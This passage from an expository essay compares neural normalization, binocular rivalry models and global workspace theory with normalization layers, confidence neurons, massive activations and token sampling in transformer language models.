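In 2012, Ling and Blake asked whether normalization explains this suppression. If a competing image only joins the normalization pool, it adds a constant to the divisor, which a strong enough target can overcome. With $n = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, a competitor that adds 0.04 to the divisor cuts the response to a target of contrast 0.2 from 80 to 44 percent of the maximum. It cuts the response to a target of contrast 1 only from 99 to 95 percent.

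Ling and Blake measured how well people detected a small target in one eye while a competitor appeared in the other. A large competitor had the effect normalization predicts. A small one lowered performance even for the strongest targets, but this effect seemed to vanish when people attended elsewhere.

Li, Carrasco and Heeger (2015), in *Deconstructing Interocular Suppression*, repeated the experiment with four observers, who each completed at least 50 trials in 45 conditions. One second after the competitor appeared, the target tilted by 4 degrees, and the observers reported the direction. Small and medium competitors lowered the ceiling on performance, while large ones had an effect like reducing the target's contrast. The best-fitting model needed both normalization and attention. In it, the competitor enlarges the divisor and also attracts attention, which strengthens responses to the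 competitor's orientation and weakens responses to the target's. The sample was small, but the result agrees with Ling and Blake's.

Suppression at one moment still isn't alternation, and normalization in its usual form can't alternate. Letting the response change gradually doesn't help as long as the divisor depends only on the inputs:

$$\tau\,\frac{dR_i}{dt} = -R_i + \frac{D_i^{\,n}}{\sigma^n + \sum_j D_j^{\,n}}$$

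For a steady input, the last term is constant and the response settles at that value. The response stays above zero for any positive drive, so no positively driven neuron is excluded.

Division can produce near-exclusion if each unit divides by the other's output instead. Suppose two units with equal inputs move gradually towards

$$R_1 = \frac{10}{1 + R_2^2}, \qquad R_2 = \frac{10}{1 + R_1^2}$$

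Both could stay at 2, but this balance is unstable. If one rises slightly, it suppresses the other more and is suppressed less in return, until the pair settles at about 9.9 and 0.1. The winner then stays ahead indefinitely, so the two alternate only if something weakens the winner or disturbs the balance.

*A Model of Binocular Rivalry and Cross-orientation Suppression* describes a rivalry model based on mutual division of this general kind, with noise in the inputs. When the division was strong, the model alternated between gratings shown to different eyes, but it also alternated strongly between the two gratings of a plaid, which people mostly see together. Said (2013), one of the model's two creators, points out in the plain-language account *New model of binocular rivalry* that the inhibition that causes competition between the eyes must also cause competition within the plaid. The pair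 tested all of the roughly 390,000 combinations of five values for eight parameters and found none that behaved plausibly in both cases.

Adding opponency neurons solved the problem. These neurons respond to the difference between the two eyes' signals and inhibit the neurons of one eye. If both eyes see the same plaid, the difference is zero and only ordinary normalization remains. With opponency neurons, rivalry was more than three times as strong for gratings in different eyes as for plaids.

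Li, Rankin and colleagues (2017), in *Attention model of binocular rivalry*, added attention and adaptation. The response of a neuron that receives input from one eye follows

$$\tau\,\frac{dR}{dt} = -R + \frac{\alpha E}{S + H^n + \sigma^n}, \qquad E = \left[D^n - w_o O\right]_+ \left[1 + w_a A\right]_+$$

The brackets set negative values to zero. $S$ is the pooled drive, $O$ is the inhibition from opponency neurons, and $A$ is the attention to the neuron's preferred orientation. The adaptation $H$ builds up slowly while the neuron is active, which weakens a winner over time. Without $O$, $A$ and $H$, the equation reduces to plain normalization. The opponency neurons subtract from the drive before the division, so unlike a divisor they can reduce it to zero.

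In simulations, attended gratings in different eyes alternated continuously. Unattended ones alternated briefly and then settled at equal strength, and plaids never alternated. The effect of attention matches brain-wave recordings, in which the signs of rivalry largely disappear when people attend to something else. But a model can produce alternation without attention, as the 2013 model did using noise.

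Noise may matter more than the other additions to either model. Brascamp (2006) found that switches between the two images can be slow and can reverse before they finish, which models with only inhibition and adaptation can't explain.

The most recent of these models applies normalization to colour. Peiso, Palmer and Shevell (2026), in *Perceptual resolution of ambiguity*, showed five observers coloured patches that swapped between the eyes 7.5 times per second. When a display has several such patches, people sometimes see them all as the same colour and sometimes as different colours. The model accounts for both outcomes. It first divides each colour's signal in these patches by that colour's total signal across the whole display. If red and green each have a strength of 4 in the patches but total 10 and 5 across the display, their normalized values are 0.4 and 0.8.

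The model then takes the larger value as the visible colour. This colour alternates because of noise, changes in gain, adaptation of the winner and recovery of the loser. Normalization affects which colour is likely to win, but it divides each colour's signal only by signals for the same colour, so neither colour suppresses the other at that stage, and the exclusion comes entirely from the separate step of taking the maximum.

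## What happens when normalization is disturbed or removed in language models

If features compete through the shared divisor, changing the divisor should change a model's predictions, and removing it should make them worse. Researchers have tried both and found that some neurons affect the predictions almost entirely through the divisor.

### Neurons that act through the final divisor

A few neurons in the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 have large output weights but barely change any logit directly. Training penalizes large weights, so these neurons should be doing something useful. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out what they do. The unembedding matrix of GPT-2 Small turns a vector of 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, and about a dozen directions in that vector have almost no effect on any of them. The neurons, known as entropy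 neurons or confidence neurons, write almost entirely along those directions.

Their output still lengthens the residual stream, which enlarges the final divisor. Let $x$ be the stream without the neuron's contribution, $r(x)$ the divisor, and $W$ the unembedding matrix with the learned gain merged into it. Leaving out the bias, the logits are $z = Wx/r(x)$. The neuron adds $a v$, where $v$ has length 1 and $Wv \approx 0$. The new logits are

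$$z' = \frac{W(x + av)}{r(x+av)} \approx \frac{Wx}{r(x+av)} = \frac{z}{T}, \qquad T = \frac{r(x+av)}{r(x)}$$

Every logit shrinks by the same factor, so $T$ acts as the softmax temperature. If $v$ is perpendicular to $x$, then $T = \sqrt{1 + a^2/\lVert x\rVert^2}$. A contribution 1.73 times as long as the rest of the stream gives $T = 2$, which would lower the probability of "Paris" in the earlier four-token example from 0.64 to 0.46.

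Dividing all the logits by the same positive number can't change their order, but the ranking can still shift slightly because the unembedding's response to these directions is small but not zero. LayerNorm also adds its bias after the division, so the bias's contribution to the logits doesn't shrink with the rest.

To check this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured the change in the model's loss over 25,600 tokens. They then repeated the test with the divisor held constant. Holding the divisor constant made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six confidence neurons it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. They found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B, the last of which uses RMSNorm.

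When GPT-2 Small processes a passage for the second time, its next-token predictions become very confident, and one confidence neuron becomes more active. Limiting that neuron to its average activation from the first pass cut the entropy of the predictions (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) by up to 70 percent. On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly worsens correct predictions but reduces the penalty for confident errors.

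A trained model uses the divisor to suppress its logits selectively in time, but it suppresses all of them together. This makes the output less like winner-take-all, as raising the temperature always does.

### Deleting an attention head

The opposite intervention shortens the stream. Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one attention head with its output on unrelated text and measured the logit of the correct next token. If $S$ is the final divisor before the replacement and $S'$ the divisor afterwards, and no other component reacts, the change is

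$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{head}$$

where $\Delta\text{head}$ is the change in the head's own contribution, measured with the old divisor. Suppose that the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and the replacement contributes nothing. If the divisor shrinks so that $S/S'$ is 1.02, the first term is +0.20 and the second −0.51. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so a 2 percent change in the divisor makes up for almost two fifths of the loss.

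In Pythia-160M, only normalization comes after a last-layer head, which makes such a head a clean test case. Rushing and Nanda took a million tokens and examined the 2 percent where one such head contributed most. When they replaced the head's output with output from other text, the normalization divisor shrank on 91 percent of those tokens. It shrank on 99 percent when they used the head's average output instead, and on all of them when they used zeros.

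Rushing and Nanda put the share due to normalization at around 30 percent across several models, but they use the figure in two ways. They measure it as the recovery through normalization divided by the head's direct contribution, with each token's value capped between 0 and 100 percent. In their discussion, they say that normalization explains at most that share of the total recovery, on average. If a model recovered half of a head's direct contribution, 30 percent of the contribution would be 60 percent of the recovery. They say that the figure is evidence that the effect exists and shouldn't be taken as precise.

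This looks like release from inhibition, in which removing one contributor strengthens the rest. The effect is indiscriminate, though, because the smaller divisor also amplifies the logits of wrong tokens. Rushing and Nanda think it is probably a side effect of the arithmetic rather than a protective mechanism the model learned.

### Removing LayerNorm from trained models

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed the shared divisor from GPT-2's LayerNorm by replacing each token's standard deviation with a fixed number, the average over many tokens. The remaining operation is linear, so one feature can no longer weaken another by increasing the divisor.

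Doing this to every layer at once ruined the models beyond repair. The team therefore removed one normalization at a time and trained the model a little further after each removal, starting with those before the feed-forward parts and ending with the one before the unembedding. They also added a penalty that pushed the final streams of different tokens towards the same standard deviation. The process took from 300 training steps for GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to 800 for GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion). As a control, they trained copies with LayerNorm intact for the same number of steps.

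The table gives the loss on held-out text from OpenWebText, the collection used for the extra training. The last column gives the gap from the original model's loss on a filtered version of The Pile, a broader collection.

| Model | LayerNorm kept | LayerNorm removed | Gap | Gap on the filtered Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 | 0.086 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 | 0.096 |
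| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 | 0.081 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

A loss gap of 0.025 means about 2.5 percent higher perplexity, and a gap of 0.096 means about 10 percent higher. Further training didn't close the gap, so LayerNorm seems to give these models a small, lasting benefit.

The filtering matters because a very small number of passages greatly raised the average loss. On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, against 2.4 for the original, although the median losses were close, at 1.09 and 1.01 respectively. The filter removes passages containing tokens, such as control characters, that never appear in OpenWebText. Without a divisor that adjusts to each token, an unfamiliar input can probably produce an unusually long residual stream vector, and therefore very large logits for the wrong tokens.

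The altered models were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53. The calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first value as 0.0019, but its confidence interval runs from 0.018 to 0.020.) Baroni and colleagues then fixed the three strongest confidence neurons at their average activation. This raised the loss of the original model but had no effect on the model without LayerNorm, where the divisor is constant and lengthening the stream no longer shrinks the logits. They suspect that losing this effect only partly explains the overconfidence, since the other layers also received more variable inputs.

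Researchers often estimate a head's direct effect on the logits by treating the final LayerNorm divisor as fixed. In the original GPT-2 Small, the average error of this estimate was 49 percent of the average size of the true effect. In the model without LayerNorm, the error was necessarily zero. Components in the original model therefore interacted strongly through the divisor, even though removing it harmed the model's performance only slightly.

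The other measurement used 480 sentences in which the model has to supply the right person's name. Baroni and colleagues swapped internal vectors between versions of a sentence and compared the actual change in the output with a linear prediction from the model's derivatives. Removing the divisor did not improve these predictions, which suggests that the attention softmax and the feed-forward response functions caused most of the failures.

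### Training without a shared divisor

GPT-2 learned its skills with LayerNorm in place. In 2025, Zhu, Chen and colleagues, in *Transformers without Normalization*, trained networks that never had it. They had noticed that when they plotted the outputs of LayerNorm against its inputs for many tokens together, the deeper layers of image and speech models gave an S-shaped curve. For any single token the points lie on a straight line, but tokens with large values have flatter lines. They replaced normalization with a function of the same shape, Dynamic Tanh or DyT:

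$$\text{DyT}(x)_i = g_i \tanh(\alpha x_i) + b_i$$

The network learns $\alpha$, which is the same for every component and every token. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a gain of 1 and no bias, (3, 2, 1, 0) becomes (0.91, 0.76, 0.46, 0). Raising the first entry to 6 raises its output to 0.995 and leaves the other three outputs unchanged, whereas RMSNorm would have lowered the second and third outputs.

In Llama models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, each trained on 200 billion tokens, the final losses with DyT and RMSNorm differed by at most 0.01. The two versions had the same average score on 15 standard tests at every size.

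DyT has no normalization pool, but features can still interfere with one another if they share a component. In the example, a feature that adds 1 to an otherwise empty component raises its output by 0.46. If another feature has already added 6 there, adding 1 raises the output by only 0.003. This suppression affects only the shared component, and it matters only when that component is far from zero. In the trained networks that Zhu and colleagues examined, about 99 percent of the values entering LayerNorm were in the nearly straight part of the curve.

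An image model reached 82.5 percent accuracy with tanh, but without any squashing function it reached 61 percent before training broke down. The learned $\alpha$ stayed close to one over the standard deviation of the layer's inputs, so it acted as a divisor that was the same for every token.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, tested many replacements for LayerNorm in the same image model to find which properties of the function matter. A straight line failed, but one cut off at a maximum and minimum reached 82.0 to 82.2 percent accuracy, close to LayerNorm's 82.3 percent. Training apparently depends more on limiting extreme values than on pooling across units.

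They also tested exclusion by a fixed threshold, flattening the functions around zero so that weak inputs produced no output. This didn't help. With tanh, accuracy fell from 82.5 to 82.1 percent when the function output zero for inputs between −1 and 1, and to 81.1 percent for inputs between −2 and 2. Training failed with a range of −3 to 3. Their best function, Derf, uses the error function, a slightly different S-shaped curve, and reached 82.8 percent. It also beat LayerNorm at generating images and classifying DNA.

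Studies disagree about whether DyT works as well as RMSNorm in language models. Qiu and colleagues trained models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens and found DyT much worse. It was stable only at the lowest of four learning rates and ended with a loss of 2.216, compared with 1.964 for RMSNorm. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens and found nearly equal perplexities, 10.0 for DyT and 10.1 for RMSNorm. The starting value of $\alpha$ may explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues found that language models are unusually sensitive to it and tuned it for each model size, while Qiu and colleagues describe a search over learning rates only. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) warns that DyT is not guaranteed to be stable in large models. It proposes a tanh whose input range depends on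 each token's statistics, which brings back a quantity shared across the token's activations.

Qiu and colleagues repaired most of the damage by adding gates, which are learned multipliers between 0 and 1. They put one set in the attention parts and another after each tanh. The second set compresses the whole vector into a few numbers and uses them to compute a separate multiplier for each component. With both sets, DyT came within 0.018 of a normalized model that had the same gates. Unlike RMSNorm, such gates can let one component suppress some components more than others. When the team added gates to RMSNorm, separate multipliers lowered the loss, but a single multiplier for the whole vector hardly improved on ordinary RMSNorm. The gain from separate multipliers was small but is consistent with the unequal pool weights in visual cortex.

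The most recent replacement goes after the softmax too. Liu, Ullah and Kumar (2026), in *LENS*, wanted transformers that run on simpler chips, without special circuits for division and exponentials. They replaced LayerNorm and the attention softmax with tiny neural networks and left the output softmax alone. The LayerNorm substitute reads a token's whole vector through 32 hidden units and produces two numbers:

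$$\text{LENSNorm}(x)_i = a(x)\,x_i + b(x)$$

LENS keeps a shared scale, since $a(x)$ depends on every component and multiplies every component, and drops only the fixed formula for it. Because $a(x)$ is limited to between 0.05 and 12, it stays positive and also preserves the order of the components. The attention substitute changes more, because its weights no longer have to add up to 1, so one position can gain weight without the others losing any.

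Liu and colleagues tested LENS on small Pythia models that they had first trained in the ordinary way. Replacing the operations and retraining all the weights lowered next-token accuracy from 31.6 to 31.4 percent with 14 million parameters, and from 37.4 to 37.0 percent with 70 million. Training the smallest model with LENS from the start gave only 30.1 percent. Because these models are tiny and LENS keeps the shared scale, the results are better evidence about the exact formula than about whether features need a common divisor.

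### Tokens with massive activations

In a few tokens, some components of the residual stream reach values in the thousands, which researchers call massive activations. These values make the divisor so large that normalization shrinks nearly all the other components. Unlike the persistently large components described earlier, which appear in most tokens, massive activations occur mainly in the first token of a text and in some punctuation and line breaks. Sun and colleagues found that, in each of seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98 percent of the tokens in the vocabulary produced them when placed first.

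One or two early feed-forward layers usually create the spikes. They strongly amplify a particular direction in their input, and only a few tokens line up with that direction. The spikes stay in the residual stream through the middle layers, until late layers cancel them by adding nearly equal values of the opposite sign.

In between, normalization suppresses the other components of a vector that contains spikes. Suppose that two of 4,096 components are at 1,000 and the rest are at 1. The root mean square is about 22, so RMSNorm returns about 45 for each spike and 0.045 for everything else. The spikes keep nearly the same ratio to one another in every affected token, so the normalized vectors are almost identical. In Llama 2 7B, their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was close to 1. Many attention heads put a large share of their weight on these vectors when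 no other token is more relevant, a pattern known as an attention sink.

This suppression is large enough that it would interest a workspace theorist, but the winner is a constant vector that carries almost no information about the text. A token's position or its role as punctuation usually triggers the suppression, rather than the strength of competing content. The suppression ends once the late layers cancel the spikes.

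Normalization doesn't create the dominant components by itself. In tests reported in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), the massive activation appeared briefly and then faded in deeper layers without the feed-forward part, but persisted throughout the network when only the RMSNorm before that part was removed. The paper concludes that the normalization mainly affects the activation's size.

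During training, though, the choice of normalization strongly affects whether spikes develop. Sun and colleagues trained versions of their 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in normalization. The sink ratio in the table measures how common attention sinks are.

| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm before each part (pre-norm) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
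| Additional RMSNorm after each part | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| DyT | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

The spikes shrank by a factor of 7 to 25, and the models got no worse. Attention sinks remained, so the networks must produce them another way. GPT-2 Medium behaved similarly when Baroni and colleagues removed its LayerNorm. The length of the first token's residual stream vector had peaked at about 3,600 but now stayed between roughly 300 and 500. The share of heads that gave the first token at least 30 percent of their attention fell only from 55 to 45 percent.

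Qiu and colleagues cut off the spikes by capping the values in the stream. Training broke down with a cap of 100 or less, while a cap of 1,000 raised the final loss slightly, from 1.964 to 1.970. When a model had gates in its attention layers, a cap of 10 raised the loss by only 0.003. The spikes evidently serve a function in ordinary models that gates can also serve.

*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) suggests that this job is to limit the training signal as it travels backwards through RMSNorm, rather than to suppress features. The paper proves that RMSNorm can amplify this signal by at most the largest gain divided by the root mean square. In the example above, the spikes lower that limit by a factor of about 22. Attention sinks concentrate the training signal on a few tokens, so a large divisor at those tokens could keep it from growing out of control. It is still a hypothesis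 that networks develop spikes for this purpose.

### Whether retraining rebuilds the suppression

The removal experiments don't rule out that normalization makes features compete. Every successful one let the weights change, either through further training or by training from scratch, so the network could have learned to suppress features in some other way.

The weights do adapt. When Liu and colleagues put LENS into a trained image model and froze the original weights, accuracy fell from 80.3 to 68.3 percent, and retraining everything brought it to 81.0 percent. But the drop before retraining isn't evidence of lost competition, because layers that learned to work with inputs of a standard size will fail when the size is wrong, whether or not any feature was suppressing another.

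In the GPT-2 models without LayerNorm, the lengths of different tokens' residual streams became more alike. Baroni and colleagues used a penalty to encourage this, but it also happened without the penalty. If the weights hold the length constant, one component can grow only if another shrinks. This resembles the effect of LayerNorm's divisor, except that the component that shrinks doesn't have to represent anything. For example, a stream of (3, 2, 1, 6) can change to (6, 2, 1, 3) and keep its length. If the last component is only filler, the first feature has grown without shrinking the second or third.

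The gates of Qiu and colleagues support the reply better, because they let the whole vector control each component and recovered most of what DyT had lost. But the models of Zhu and of Sun, which had neither gates nor a pool, did as well as normalized ones. Those models may have learned suppression in their feed-forward weights, as normalized models may too, but none of these experiments tested for it.

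The reply also weakens the claim it is meant to support. If ordinary weights can supply whatever competition a model needs, then the presence or absence of LayerNorm isn't evidence about whether the model's contents compete.

A direct test would be to strengthen one feature, such as "France", in two models trained on the same text, one with RMSNorm and one with DyT, and measure how the other features change. In the RMSNorm model, all features perpendicular to "France" should weaken by the same factor at the next normalization. In the DyT model, any learned suppression would mostly have to pass through an attention or feed-forward layer first, and it could weaken "Italy" without weakening "plural noun".

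## Whether the inhibition is global in the sense of workspace theory

"Global" has more than one meaning in neuroscience, so suppression inside a language model could be global in one sense without being the kind that global workspace theory requires. Deco and Rolls (2002) used the word for how far inhibition reaches. In their model of the visual system, inhibition in the primary visual cortex reaches only nearby neurons, while in the inferior temporal cortex, where neurons represent whole objects, it reaches every neuron in the module. RMSNorm is global in this sense because its normalization pool is the token's whole vector.

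Workspace theory also requires the rivals to lose throughout the workspace and the winner to reach the rest of the brain.

### How local inhibition excludes a content everywhere

*A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks* (Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux, 1998) divides the brain into two kinds of circuit. Specialized processors have mostly local connections, so several representations can coexist in them. Workspace neurons are spread over many areas, especially prefrontal and parietal cortex, and long axons link them to one another. One group of workspace neurons becomes active together and the rest fall silent, so the workspace holds only one representation at a time. That representation can persist when the input changes, until attention fails or the brain's evaluation circuits evaluate it negatively.

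The long axons are excitatory, so they can't inhibit distant rivals directly. Dehaene and Changeux (2005), in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, simulated one solution. Their network had a hierarchy of four areas. Each area had a column of 80 excitatory and 40 inhibitory neurons for each of two possible stimuli. The inhibitory neurons connected only within their own area, to their own column and, five times as strongly, to the competing column. Excitatory connections ran up from each area to the next and down to all the lower ones. The downward connections were twice as strong between columns for the same stimulus.

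If a stimulus lasted long enough, its activity reached the top of the hierarchy, and the higher areas then excited the lower ones. The columns for that stimulus kept one another active in all four areas and suppressed the rival column in each, so the exclusion was global even though every inhibitory connection was local.

A small extension of the earlier two-unit circuit shows why this works. Suppose that each of $m$ areas contains both units, with the same inputs everywhere. Each unit inhibits its local rival with strength $b$, as before, and also excites the units for the same content in the other areas with strength $w$. While both contents are active, the gap between them changes at the rate

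$$\frac{d(r_1 - r_2)}{dt} = \big(b + (m-1)w - 1\big)(r_1 - r_2) + (I_1 - I_2)$$

With $b = 0.6$ and $w = 0.2$, a single area can't pick a winner between similar inputs because $b$ is below 1. Linking four areas raises the total to $0.6 + 3 \times 0.2 = 1.2$, which is above 1, so the difference between the contents grows until one is silent in all four.

Long-range excitation also sustains the winner. In a single isolated column of the 2005 simulation, firing died away as soon as the stimulus ended. In the full network, brief stimuli above a threshold duration all set off 200 to 300 milliseconds of firing. Without the downward connections, this ignition never happened. When Dehaene and Changeux presented the same 15-millisecond stimulus 100 times, close to the threshold, the first wave of activity appeared on most trials, but the later activity was either strong or almost absent. Ignition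 ended because active neurons gradually became harder to excite. With that adaptation switched off, the firing continued more or less indefinitely.

In some of these models, inhibition also keeps signals stable. *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis* (Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues, 2020) describes a later simulation, based on the measured connections of the macaque brain, in which local inhibition must balance excitation for a signal to travel stably up the hierarchy. LayerNorm resembles this balancing inhibition more than the inhibition that suppresses competing signals, because it also keeps activity on a workable scale from layer to layer.

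### The attentional blink

The main evidence for exclusion is the attentional blink. When people look for two targets in a rapid stream of images or letters and see the first, they often miss the second if it arrives within about 400 milliseconds.

Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux reproduced the attentional blink in a 2003 simulation. The first target ignited the workspace, which inhibited the columns for other stimuli. The second target still set off an initial wave of activity, but it couldn't ignite the workspace until the workspace was free. The 2005 model behaved in the same way when the first ignition was spontaneous, like a passing thought. A stimulus that arrived during the spontaneous ignition travelled part of the way up the hierarchy and died out, though one that arrived just before prevented the ignition.

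Dehaene (2026) reviews the human evidence in *La temporalité du traitement conscient*. In a 2005 experiment, brain waves at about 96 and 180 milliseconds were the same whether or not people saw the second of two targets. They diverged at around 270 milliseconds, and the later waves were all-or-none, like people's ratings of how visible the target had been. In a 2017 experiment, people saw 12 images at a rate of nine per second and reported one. A decoder could identify every image from brain activity, including the ones they did not report. The target image first gained a partial, graded boost, in an activity pattern typical of about 170 milliseconds after an image appears. An all-or-none selection followed, in a pattern typical of about 370 milliseconds, and it matched what people reported.

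A target can also lose only temporarily. If no later image covers the second target, people usually see it, but the late part of their brain response to it is delayed until they have finished with the first target. They are unaware of the delay and judge that the second target appeared around the time they completed the first task.

This is strong evidence for a late stage that handles one thing at a time, but it is less certain that this stage is consciousness. Mashour and colleagues acknowledge an unresolved dispute over the latest of these waves. That wave disappears when a stimulus is irrelevant to the task, even if people report having seen it, so it may reflect what people do with a percept afterwards.

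Timing matters more for the comparison with LayerNorm. Normalization in visual cortex is part of the early, graded processing that survives the attentional blink, and Busse and colleagues recorded it even in anaesthetized cats. So if LayerNorm matched cortical normalization perfectly, it would be an unconscious process under workspace theory.

### What the theory requires and what the simulations assume

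It would be unfair to reject a transformer for lacking something that was only a modelling choice. Changeux and Dehaene (2008), in *The Neuronal Workspace Model*, call their simulations "partial and incomplete". The detailed simulations covered only part of the workspace, and the modellers assumed that its highest area would contact others they did not simulate. They therefore simulated exclusion and persistence but only assumed broadcasting. The four areas, the two stimuli and the purely local inhibition were also simplifications, and Dehaene and Changeux say that the 200 to 300 millisecond duration depends on the parameters they chose.

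All versions of the theory require that a content entering the workspace keep its rivals out, outlast its input, and become available to many specialized processors. It is less clear how strict the limit on capacity should be. Dehaene (2026), lecturing on Baars's original theory, describes a single coalition of processors that sends its outputs to the workspace at any moment, while *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates* allows "a small number of items". The simulations can't distinguish between these limits, because a network with two stimuli has little room for a third item.

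A single content can also have many features. In the account of Mashour and colleagues, the workspace joins an object's colour, shape and position into one state, although different brain areas represent them. The competition is between whole contents, each made up of features that cooperate.

### The pool of each operation

The table compares the operations with workspace ignition on these three requirements, and adds what competes in each.

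| Operation | What competes | Excludes losers | Persists | Broadcasts a winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm or RMSNorm | All components of one token's vector, at one point in one layer | No | No, each normalization starts afresh | No, there is no winner |
| Attention softmax | Positions up to the current one, within one head | No, but weights can come very close to zero | No, every head computes new weights for every token | Only to the current token's stream |
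| Output softmax and random draw | The whole vocabulary, once per token | Yes, at the draw | Yes, as part of the text | Yes, to all later tokens |
| Cortical normalization | Mostly nearby or similarly tuned neurons | Not usually | About as long as the input | No |
| Workspace ignition | Contents, across the whole workspace | Yes | Yes, beyond the end of the input | Yes, to processors throughout the brain |

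Attention is the only one of the three transformer operations that makes different parts of the text compete, and what it selects can depend on the task. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, found that the question put to a vision-language model affects which concepts they can read from its internal states. But GPT-2 Small has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, so it runs 144 of these competitions for every token, and each can give the most weight to a different position. Workspace theory requires one winner for the whole system, and nothing in the attention softmax makes the heads give the most weight to the same position.

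### Normalization as workspace inhibition

One argument for treating normalization as global inhibition is that its divisor covers many kinds of features. At the token "is" in "The capital of France is", features for grammar, geography and writing style all contribute to one sum. No known pool in visual cortex mixes such different things. Each divisor acts at only one point in one layer, but the inhibitory neurons in the 2005 simulation were just as local, and the exclusion became global because excitation linked the areas. The residual stream might provide that link in a transformer, since every layer's input includes the output of earlier layers. On this view, normalization is only one part of a workspace.

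That reply is reasonable, but the comparison fails at a more basic point. Workspace inhibition depends on which content is winning, and the 1998 model shows how much this matters. It simulated the Stroop task, in which people see a colour word printed in a different colour, such as "red" in green ink, and have to name the ink. Reading is the more practised skill, so the word has the stronger connection to speech. In the model, the activity of an excitatory unit is

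$$S = \text{sigmoid}\big(S_{\text{asc}}\,F(S_{\text{desc}})\big)$$

where $S_{\text{asc}}$ is the unit's ordinary input and $S_{\text{desc}}$ is the signal from the workspace. The sigmoid is an S-shaped function that keeps activity between 0 and 1. The factor $F$ is 1 when the workspace sends nothing, rises towards 2 when it supports the unit, and falls towards 0 when it opposes it.

Suppose the word unit has an input of 3 and the ink unit an input of 2. Without the workspace, their activities are 0.95 and 0.88, so the word wins. If the workspace sets $F$ to 0.5 for the word and 1.5 for the ink, the activities become 0.82 and 0.95, and the ink wins. Normalization also multiplies the inputs, but RMSNorm uses the same multiplier for both units, so the weaker input stays weaker.

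A shared divisor also suppresses related features as much as competing ones. If "France", "country" and "capital" form one content, a workspace would let them reinforce one another while suppressing a competing content. Under RMSNorm, strengthening "country" weakens "France" and the competitor by the same factor.

Layer normalization also acts on each token separately. GPT-2 Small normalizes each token's vector 25 times, twice in each layer and once at the end, so a text of 1,000 tokens involves 25,000 separate divisors. In the attentional blink, two targets that arrive at different moments compete for one workspace. Two words in a prompt never share a divisor, so normalization alone could not produce a blink between them.

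The direction of processing is a further obstacle. König and Negrello point out that a transformer's forward pass is essentially feedforward, whereas feedback is everywhere in the cortex. A content that became dominant at layer 10 of GPT-2 Small could not suppress its rival at layer 3. Dehaene and Changeux's network lost ignition altogether when they disabled the downward connections. A deep enough stack of layers can imitate feedback, as in the earlier example of layers with thresholds, but the exclusion would then come more from the weights in the feed-forward parts than from the divisor.

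### The sampled word as a broadcast winner

The token that a language model samples is a much better candidate. Sampling picks one token, drops all the others, and adds the chosen one to the text. Every layer can then use it in processing every later token, as long as it remains in the context window. It is also the only route from the last layer back to the first, so it provides a kind of feedback that a single forward pass lacks.

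Sampling a token is also a narrow bottleneck. One choice from GPT-2's vocabulary can carry at most $\log_2 50{,}257$, or about 15.6 bits, while the final residual stream of GPT-2 Small can hold up to 12,288 bits at 16 bits per component. If a workspace is where a rich parallel system has to settle on one small thing at a time, the sampled token fits the description well.

One objection is that the choice comes too late, after every layer has finished its work on the current token. In the Stroop simulation, a closer match for the output softmax is a set of four naming units outside the workspace, one for each colour name, which competed through lateral inhibition. When the task was to read the word, the stronger word input won this competition quickly, and the model needed no workspace activity. The workspace became necessary only when the model had to name the ink. After the switch, the model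 made a run of errors and tried different workspace patterns for about 30 trials before settling on one that strengthened the ink signal and suppressed the word signal before they reached the naming units. The output softmax chooses among responses, as the naming units did, but does not change the signals that feed into that choice.

This objection is weaker for long texts than for single words. When a model writes out a calculation, it uses each step in the next, so the words already sampled govern later processing. The text is then partly a response and partly a shared record that the whole network uses.

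The harder problem is that information can bypass the sampled word. When the model processes the next token, its attention heads can read the internal states of all earlier tokens. Suppose the model samples "a" after "The capital of France is", although "Paris" had the higher score. "Paris" is missing from the text, but the stream at "is" may still represent it strongly, and later tokens can read it there. At each layer, attention reads the streams as they entered that layer, so only what the last layer adds to the stream has to pass through the sampled word to affect later tokens. The 15.6-bit limit therefore applies to the text, not to the flow of information inside the model.

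A missed target in the attentional blink also leaves traces, and the early brain response to it is intact. But according to the theory, those traces can't reach the processors for report, memory and planning unless they enter the workspace. In a transformer, information about a word that isn't sampled can still reach most later processing. The sampled word also isn't always a content in the theory's sense. "Paris" might be one, but "a" reveals almost nothing about what the model is representing.

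### How assessments of AI consciousness treat the bottleneck

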